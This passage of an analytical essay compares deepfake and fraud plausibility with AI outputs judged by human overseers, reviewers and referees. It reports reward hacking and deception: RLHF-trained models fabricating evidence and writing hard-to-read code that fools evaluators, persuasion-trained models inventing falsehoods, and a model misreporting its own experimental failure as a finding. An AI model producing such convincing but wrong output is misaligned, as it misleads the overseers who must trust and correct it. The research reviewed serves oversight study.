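| −0.2 (viewers sympathise with the victim) | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

With a *k* of 0.5, the forger gives up little by being implausible. With a *k* of 1, acceptance makes no difference at all.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, found a similar gap between how credible a video seemed and how it affected viewers. They showed 802 Austrians a social media post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The video was genuine, genuine with a misleading caption, crudely edited or a deepfake. Participants rated the edited video and the deepfake as low in credibility, but both left people with a false belief, and the deepfake also harmed their view of von der Leyen. The same caution about averages applies here.

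Corrections did help in another experiment. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) tested 2,085 people's reactions to fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation whether the technique was crude or advanced, but a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it. Perhaps the videos did harm mainly because people believed them, and a correction can undo that belief. Many people find it much easier to believe that a politician is corrupt than that Pelosi sided with the rioters. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

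### What the two countries add

The *Communication Research* experiment supports part of each view. Viewers compared the speeches with what they knew of the speaker, which is consistent with the believability argument, but the politicians still suffered, as Cavedon-Taylor's point about association would predict.

The study also offers a rough test of what protects voters. The researchers picked the Netherlands because people there trust the press more and politics is less polarised. The Dutch should have been better protected if the believability argument is right, and more exposed if Cavedon-Taylor's is, but the two groups reacted in nearly the same way. The comparison supports neither explanation, though it can't settle the question, because the politicians and scripts differed between the two countries and trust in the press is not the same as honesty among politicians.

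Many people who make political deepfakes don't seem to be trying to convince viewers that they are real. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) sorted 70 examples from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they were realistic and whether they flattered their subject.

| | Flattering | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 10.1% | 11.6% |
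| Unrealistic | 43.5% | 34.8% |

Only about eight of the 70 items in the sample were the realistic smears that most warnings are about. The largest group showed favoured politicians in obviously invented scenes, sometimes with P'Nut, a squirrel whose killing by animal control had become a political cause. The makers of these pictures lose nothing by making them absurd. But the sample comes from a database of reported incidents, which would not include a smear that fooled everyone.

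Cavedon-Taylor's claim that political deepfakes are rare is also out of date. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checking organisation checks, although this figure covers all subjects, not just politics. Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) describes AI-generated advertisements spreading before the US midterms. Deepfakes may still have little effect on votes, but a lack of interest among forgers no longer explains why.

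### Fraud needs no surprise

A fraudster wants the victim to act, usually by paying, and doesn't need to tell them anything surprising. The most useful request is one the victim has carried out many times before. Keeping the request plausible doesn't reduce the fraudster's gain, because an ordinary invoice, once paid, brings in as much as a strange one for the same amount.

Cavedon-Taylor describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone and persuaded an employee of a British energy company, who knew the executive, to send $243,000 to a supposed supplier. Cavedon-Taylor takes this as a sign that fake recordings of politicians could already mislead voters. The voice was evidently good enough, but Cavedon-Taylor overlooks how plausible the request was. Executives do ask employees to pay suppliers, whereas a smear has to show a politician doing something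 voters did not expect.

The best-known case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee there had received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, so the fraudsters held a video call with deepfakes of the financial officer and several other colleagues. Reassured, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million (US$25 million).

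The employee was right to find the request implausible, because finance directors don't usually arrange secret payments by message. The call didn't make the request any more normal, but it seemed to settle who was making it, which mattered more. For someone who thinks that nobody could fake several colleagues at once on a live call, seeing them is close to proof, and no reasonable doubt about the request would outweigh it.

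The call itself was also ordinary. Colleagues meet all the time, so nothing about the scene prompted a second look. The forgers put the implausible part of their story in the message and used a plausible scene to make it believable. Phoning the financial officer on a known number would have been a better check than studying the faces, because the result doesn't depend on how likely anything looks.

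Fraudsters also need far fewer people to believe them. A political forger has to persuade many voters and keep them persuaded until they vote. The fraudsters at Arup had to fool only one employee, and only until the money was transferred. A 1% chance of taking US$25 million would be worth about US$250,000, roughly the amount taken in the 2019 fraud. Nobody knows the real success rate, because companies seldom publicise calls that fooled no one.

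### Photographs of damaged goods

False refund and insurance claims pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The claimant needs a picture of something common, such as a cracked screen or a mouldy loaf. Tan and colleagues used 200 genuine photographs of this kind and 1,200 synthetic ones in their experiment. They had an AI model describe each genuine photograph, then gave the description to six generators. The synthetic pictures therefore showed the same kinds of damage as the real ones, and their content gave participants little help in telling them apart.

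The participants, who had no forensic training, were right 64.8% of the time. They accepted 34.6% of the synthetic pictures and rejected 35.8% of the genuine ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.76.

| Kind of evidence | Synthetic pictures accepted | Genuine pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged electronics | 43.1% | 31.2% |
| Spoiled food | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Clothing defects | 38.3% | 32.5% |
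| Damaged plants | 37.4% | 35.7% |
| Household damage | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| Delivery scenes | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Product defects | 35.1% | 27.5% |
| Receipts and lists | 29.1% | 51.3% |
| Car damage | 27.8% | 38.0% |
| Environmental damage | 27.6% | 38.6% |

Most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to mean much, and the figures for household damage are based on only 71 judgements. Still, a false claimant would do better with a fake image of a broken phone than with a fake receipt.

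Some participants relied on everyday experience. One asked of a receipt, "what drink costs that much?" The participant who rejected the burnt toast with tomatoes was right, but the prompt for that picture came from a description of a genuine photograph, which presumably showed a similar plate. The same reasoning would have led the participant to reject that photograph too.

AI models made different mistakes. Tan and colleagues gave the same pictures to four general-purpose models. None rejected a genuine photograph, but on average they caught only 44.1% of the synthetic ones, and just 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. All four accepted the toast picture as genuine with high confidence. A shop that relied on one of these models would accept honest customers' claims but would also pay most of the false claims made with the best generators.

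In a real dispute, the person deciding would also have information that the participants lacked, such as the claimant's history and testimony from both sides. This information can make a claim implausible even when the picture is plausible. For example, a photograph of a cracked screen is ordinary, but it would be suspicious if it were the fifth one a customer had sent in this year.

### Which forgers pay for plausibility

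Forgers lose the most by keeping content plausible when they want viewers to believe something new and damaging about a person the viewers know well. The closer the fake stays to the person's record, the less viewers learn from it. Forgers should lose less when the target is a little-known politician, who has no familiar record to contradict, or when the lie exaggerates an existing reputation. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments varied how well viewers knew the target.

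Forgers who want to ridicule someone or associate them with something bad have the least need for plausible content. Their fakes can do some harm even if viewers don't believe them, although in the one experiment that followed people for a week, the harm mostly faded.

Fraudsters and false claimants give up almost nothing by staying plausible. They are limited in how much they can ask for, since a request for an unusually large payment is itself suspicious. Arup lost its money in 15 separate transfers, which suggests that even this limit is easy to avoid once the victim trusts the person asking.

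## AI answers trained on human approval

Forgers make their content plausible because they want people to accept it. Training an AI model on people's approval can also produce plausible errors, even if the developer doesn't intend them. These errors are a problem for overseers, the people who decide whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Overseers already know that an AI system wrote the answer, so they have to judge whether it is true rather than whether it is genuine. But if they have nothing to check it against, they have to consider whether the content is likely, much as someone would with a suspicious photograph.

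### How preferences become a score

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a language model's answers more useful. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people rate or compare several answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge unrated answers. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

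When people compare answers in pairs, a common formula for the reward model's prediction is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will split evenly between them. When answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. The formula does not include whether an answer is true, so a correct answer scores higher only if people tend to prefer correct answers and the reward model has learned to recognise them. A scorer trained on viewers' complaints about generated video has the same limitation.

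### Why approval can rise without correctness

Suppose that a share *c* of a model's answers is correct, and that evaluators accept a share *h* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

approval = *c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly (*c*), and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers (*h*) and 40% of its wrong ones (*f*). They then approve 60% of its answers overall. The model could raise this to 70% by answering 75% of questions correctly, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve 60% of them. On a hard task, the second may be much easier to learn.

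Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to reading questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Another 10 people, all students with Python programming experience, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

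The researchers dropped evaluators who were careless or who agreed blindly with the model. Those who remained earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF.

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One imitated human judgements of similar arguments. The other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too little human feedback to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This approximated human checking, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

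| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Rise in wrong answers accepted | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |
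| The same rise relative to the starting rate | 59% | 50% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. The relative increases are much larger.

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it was about 52% before training and 50% after, according to a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

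The first two rows of the table can be used to estimate roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers and how much to right ones. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the increase in wrongly accepted answers, as a share of all answers, would be half the sum of the changes in the two rows, and the increase in rightly accepted answers would be half the difference. By this estimate, evaluators accepted 8.4 points more wrong answers and 1 point more right ones with the general reward model. With the task-specific reward model, they accepted 10.8 points more wrong answers and 4.8 points fewer right ones. In programming, the whole increase in approval came from wrong programs.

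The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the model's answers after its training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each setting, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

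### What made the wrong answers convincing

Even before RLHF, the model invented evidence for its answers, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, so evaluators could reject it. Some arguments also started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, the invented or selectively quoted evidence fitted the answer better, and the arguments were more consistent, with subtler errors of reasoning. According to Wen and colleagues, the model fabricated statistics to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and one evaluator accepted the answer with the comment, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

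Nonsense helps identify bad answers as long as they contain more of it than good answers do. Rewarding an AI for human approval removes the nonsense but not necessarily the errors. The dating and freelance profiles that researchers selected for seeming human lost their warning signs in a similar way.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer of the common mistakes people look for and passed more of the simple tests evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout let evaluators find the error easily. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluators thought of.

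### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this experiment, but found problems in its code. For the reading questions, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the language model. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check an answer against it and could reward only how the argument sounded.

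Repeating the original training with the general reward model produced a model that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Giving both models the full story, switching to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and letting it reason step by step raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With Llama 3.1 but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

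These are serious problems for the reading results, but Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers. Nobody has shown those answers to evaluators, so they could be more or less convincing than before.

The programming results are less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

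In a reply included in the same post, the original team points out that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies without the computing power of the largest labs may still have to do so. The team also says it withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because a person with little time cannot check every answer against a long document either.

That is a fair description of a hurried evaluator. But the paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these limits, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally give the reward model the document. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a model learns when the reward depends on how an argument sounds, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people,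 and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

Another part of the original study supports the idea that the reward caused the problem. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a developer who looked only at approval might have rejected the better model. Evaluators accepted far fewer additional wrong answers than after the original training. On the reading questions, the explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "not sure".

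### Misleading answers without an intention to mislead

Nobody told the models in these experiments to deceive anyone, but training made any answer more likely if evaluators rewarded it, even a misleading one. Misleading answers that arise this way may be harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to identify deliberately planted flaws in programs, which it does almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained.

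Other researchers have measured similar side effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the evaluator's top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. In tests set in a marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The study measured satisfaction and wording, not how many people would have believed something false.

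*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the reward depended only on how far the model shifted a receiver's belief. For one small model facing a stubborn receiver, the average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86, and nearly all of its attempts came to include false information. With a neutral receiver, 73% of attempts included false information. The experiment involved no human evaluators, and ordinary RLHF does not reward persuasion this directly, but the results show that a model can learn to fabricate claims when its reward does not depend on whether they are true.

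A model can also mislead people because someone asked it to. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet or paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong quiz answers. The odds of a correct answer were about 4.6 times as high when Claude argued for the right answer as when it argued for a wrong one, compared with 2.5 times for the human persuaders. People who believe a wrong answer are equally misinformed whether the model was told to persuade them or learned to be convincing from a flawed reward.

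### Models that stopped avoiding questions

A refusal, or text that makes no sense as an answer, is an obvious warning to an overseer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that such warnings had become rarer. They compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM families, using questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule.

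Zhou and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and measured

share of failures that are wrong answers = incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early model gives 30 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 non-answers, and a later model gives 60 correct answers, 38 wrong ones and 2 non-answers. The later model is right twice as often. But 95% of its failures are wrong answers rather than non-answers, compared with 29% for the early model, so its failures are much harder to notice.

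In the data, larger models that had received further training were correct more often, but they avoided answering much less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Instead, these models gave more wrong answers that looked sensible. Avoidance did not reliably increase on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

In a separate survey, people, mostly non-experts, judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They accepted between 10% and 40% of wrong answers in most cases, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them. They did well only on easy additions and many of the anagrams. Anyone can check an anagram by comparing the letters, so participants did not need to rely on how plausible the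 answer seemed.

This study shows that a useful warning disappeared in the further-trained models, but not that RLHF alone removed it. Those models include versions of BLOOM that had learned from example tasks without any human ratings, and many of the early models' non-answers were just irrelevant text.

Rewarding correctness can also discourage models from declining to answer. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers told leading models that they could decline to answer and that wrong answers carried severe penalties. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses 100 and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports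 that larger models were no better at declining unanswerable questions, and that extra training in reasoning made models worse at it.

### How well people catch newer models' errors

The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old. The more recent experiments below measure how people handle errors in AI output, but none compares a current model before and after training on human approval, so they cannot show whether that training made the errors harder to catch.

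Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of about three people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which is about 29% of the model's errors. People who had seen the model's answers might catch more of its errors than that, because someone who doesn't know the right answer may still notice a bad argument for a wrong one.

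Xu and colleagues then took 191 questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where they were wrong. The final test had only 122 questions, so a small real benefit is still possible.

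A different kind of help worked better on some tasks. When the model split a question into parts and people answered the parts on which it had low confidence, accuracy rose by 25 points on reading questions from the collection Wen and colleagues used. That figure comes from at most 30 questions, and the method did not improve deception detection.

Encouraging people to be more critical may change only their response bias. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people given different prompts to reflect reviewed plans and drafts from an AI system, some of which contained errors. The group prompted to think about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts but had the lowest overall accuracy, which implies that it doubted more of the good ones.

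*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether obvious errors make people wary of an AI tool, much as an absurd scene makes them doubt a photograph. In the study, 577 US adults watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. For some participants the errors were in the simplest diagrams, and for others in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

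Average bids for the chance to use the tool fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen it fail at easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen it fail at hard ones, and the difference was not significant. The number of errors also lowered bids less than one might expect, since the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five if the tool's later success rate had matched what people had seen. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well. The experiment measured how much they relied on the tool. It doesn't show how well they would have found the errors themselves, because the researchers told them which diagrams were wrong.

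Being able to test the output should help people notice errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code into which researchers had inserted small, realistic bugs, and 89.57% of their sessions ended in success. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the share of bugs that students noticed, because some may have replaced the faulty code without finding out what was wrong with it.

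More skilled evaluators should catch more errors, but Wen and colleagues did not compare people of different ability, and the participants in the survey by Zhou and colleagues were mostly non-experts. Expertise also helps only if people use it, and the expert scientists who assessed AI-written reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did not always verify claims about a paper's code. One used Claude Code, an AI tool, to check some claims and did not go through the code manually for another claim. A second scientist thought a claim seemed correct but had not read all the code.

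*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online. An outside source can expose an error that sounds plausible. But the survey relied on people's own reports and did not measure how often they checked or how many errors they found.

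Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking altogether if AI is right often enough. This could be partly because checking becomes less rewarding. Suppose an overseer flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of a model's answers are wrong, one in four flags is a false alarm. If only 5% are wrong, the overseer flags 30 wrong answers and 190 right ones in every 1,000, so about six in seven flags are false alarms. An overseer who tires of these and accepts everything will let through 50 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 20.

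## Referees and code reviewers who check AI-assisted work

Most people who judged AI answers in the experiments above had a few minutes and no special knowledge. Academic referees and code reviewers know their field and can spend days on a difficult item, but they still fall back on plausibility when they have more to check than they can read.

### What a polished paper used to show

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) says referees have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method, because a polished manuscript meant months of work. Kostakos thinks this did no harm while good writing took a lot of effort.

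Good prose is evidence that an author understands a proof only if it is harder to produce without that understanding. Before AI, an author who understood a proof could write it up in a few weeks, while one who didn't would get stuck. With AI, both can produce a competent manuscript the same day, so good prose becomes little evidence of understanding.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is concerned about AI-assisted papers even when they are correct. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, or make progress on them, without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee expects that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results, which would spoil a conference where researchers go to learn from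 each other.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In early November 2026, its public list had 1,665 papers, about 2.1 times the earlier number. That count may have fallen since, because STOC treats a paper without a video by November 16 as withdrawn. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, so there is no sign that STOC's new rules reduced submissions, though nobody knows how many it would have received without them.

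### What STOC asks for instead

STOC now limits each author to five submissions and says the purpose is to control volume. The limit also gives prolific authors a reason not to submit a weak paper, since it might take the place of a better one. It doesn't stop newcomers from each submitting a single generated paper. The committee is particularly worried about them because people who don't know the field's standards can't be expected to hold back work that falls short.

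Submissions are also public and carry their authors' names, so authors who submit an empty paper risk their reputation. This partly replaces the months of work they once had to risk, but it deters people less if they have no reputation in the field. Seeing names also lets referees treat well-known authors more leniently than unknown ones, which anonymous review was meant to prevent.

The most direct replacement for the old signal is a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare the slides with AI but require one of them to appear on screen and give the talk. An author who understands the proof can record this in an afternoon, and any other author will have to learn the proof first, which is what the committee wanted.

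A recording is weaker evidence than a conversation, though, because an author can read out a script that an AI model wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question. Referees may also have to decide whether the speaker is real, as the Arup employee had to on the video call.

Referees don't have to watch the videos. Watching all 1,665 would take about 555 to 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members if they divided them up. But referees may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct proof could therefore be rejected because its speaker was nervous, much as a genuine recording can be wrongly flagged as synthetic.

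STOC describes the rules as experiments and plans to use the results to improve future conferences. Its explanation does not specify how the committee will measure whether a rule has worked.

In its call for papers, STOC also says it will give exposition substantial weight and may reject hard-to-follow papers without a full review. Kostakos draws the opposite conclusion from the same development and wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. Clear writing still saves readers time, even if it no longer shows effort. But if AI-written manuscripts are uniformly fluent, the papers that fail on exposition will mostly be ones people wrote themselves. Grammatical errors in the dating and freelance profiles were a sign of a human author for a similar reason.

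Authors can also overlook flaws in work they understand. Before the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini tuned for mathematical rigour, and the machine-learning conference ICML ran a similar trial. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These authors were about to submit, so they presumably found their arguments convincing. The figure is self-reported, and authors who already had doubts may have been more willing to take part.

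### Twice as much code and fewer human readers

Software companies also ask people to approve work that AI helped to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

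| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI and cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

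The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. If the percentages in the table start from the same period as these totals, reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (32% of 3.1, against 11% of 1). Both before and after, people approved about half of all changes without comment. The records don't show whether they read those changes carefully or only glanced at them.

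AI reviewers may not fully replace the missing human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared reviews of scientific papers and found that two human reviewers overlapped on only 3.4% of their points, while AI reviewers overlapped with each other on 20.9%, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person does. But 81.8% of the points that only the AI reviewers raised were correct, so they found real problems that people had missed. These findings may not apply to code review.

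### Whether reversals measure missed errors

If reviewers were letting through more bad code, developers would probably undo more of it later. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and it did not rise when developers started using AI. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

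A wrong change leads to a reversal only if someone notices the error and decides to undo the change instead of patching it:

share reversed = share with an error × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors undone

Suppose 4% of changes contain an error, people notice half of these, and they undo half of what they notice. They then undo 1% of all changes. If 8% contain an error but people notice only a quarter of them, they still undo 1%. Less human review could both let more errors in and leave fewer people who know the code well enough to notice them.

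The company's rapid growth also affects the measure. He and colleagues divided the number of reversals in a period by all changes made in that period, rather than measuring what share of changes were later reversed. The total number of changes grew by nearly 9% a month on average, so a reversal made a year after the error is divided by about 2.7 times as many changes as there were when the error was made. This barely affects errors that surface within days, but those that take a year count for much less. Errors from the last months of the study may not have surfaced yet.

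The estimated number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature.

So the company probably did not start releasing code that broke immediately. It would reverse a change that crashed the service within a day, however sensible the change looked in review, but a discount that rounds the wrong way for a few customers could stay in the code for years, so reversals are a poor measure of errors of that kind.

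### What close reading finds

The research group Epoch AI has measured AI work against the standard it expects of its own staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met this standard, including the two at the top of the group's index of AI capabilities. People graded the work by hand.

The October round gives a better idea of what such graders catch. It had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65% of the graders' criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

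In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would find nothing odd in it, since AI models often fail at tasks. To catch the mistake, a reader had to check the settings and ask what else could have caused the failures. By contrast, anyone could see that a chart by Claude Fable 5.1 was cluttered.

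These graders knew the work because they do it themselves, and the evaluation took more effort than most benchmarks. It doesn't measure how many of the errors a hurried reader would have missed, because nobody gave the same reports to hurried readers. Close reading is also no longer necessary for every task. Epoch AI dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

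### Tests and computer-checked proofs

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the known answer. It makes no difference whether the code looks elegant or absurd. But a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and nobody fitted the program to them. The second assumption failed for the models that learned to satisfy human evaluators, because their wrong programs passed the simple tests people thought of. If one model writes both a program and its tests, the same misreading of the task can appear in both.

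A computer-checked proof can cover every case at once. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. How persuasive or strange the argument seems has no effect on the result.

The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a developer proves that a sorting program always returns a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that theorem. The theorem must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Familiar notation can mislead readers too. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

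Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement looks right, and they can miss plausible mistakes in it. Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, although the definitions behind a short statement can be long.

None of STOC's five changes requires a computer-checked proof, and requiring one would solve only part of the committee's problem. A checked proof may be unimportant, or its authors may not understand it. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Dana Moshkovitz studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Moshkovitz worked with other experts, GPT-6 Astra, and Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and then gave two whiteboard talks to explain the proof to colleagues. Confirming that every step was valid would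 not have helped them understand it in that way.

### How far the comparison with synthetic media goes

Unlike viewers of a clip, who ask where it came from, referees and other overseers mainly ask whether the work is correct. STOC allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. Origin still matters when STOC's referees suspect that AI wrote a paper its authors don't understand, in which case they may consult the video.

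Referees have had good reason to doubt a solution to a famous problem from someone they have never heard of. That reason becomes weaker if AI lets people solve problems they do not understand, as STOC's committee believes. Referees who keep relying on it will reject correct proofs, just as viewers reject genuine recordings of unexpected events.

The comparison is weaker on motive. A forger gains when viewers believe something false, whereas an author with a flawed proof usually doesn't know about the flaw and would want to. But flawed work can get through without any dishonesty if people keep trying. If each conference has an 80% chance of catching an error, an author who submits the unchanged paper to up to three conferences has a 49% chance of getting it accepted somewhere. A target such as the software company's also rewards getting changes approved, though He and colleagues found little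 sign that developers gamed it by splitting up their work, since the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

AI developers can also train models towards correctness by rewarding passed tests or checked proofs instead of approval. Forgers have no equivalent method, because improving a fake recording doesn't make it genuine.

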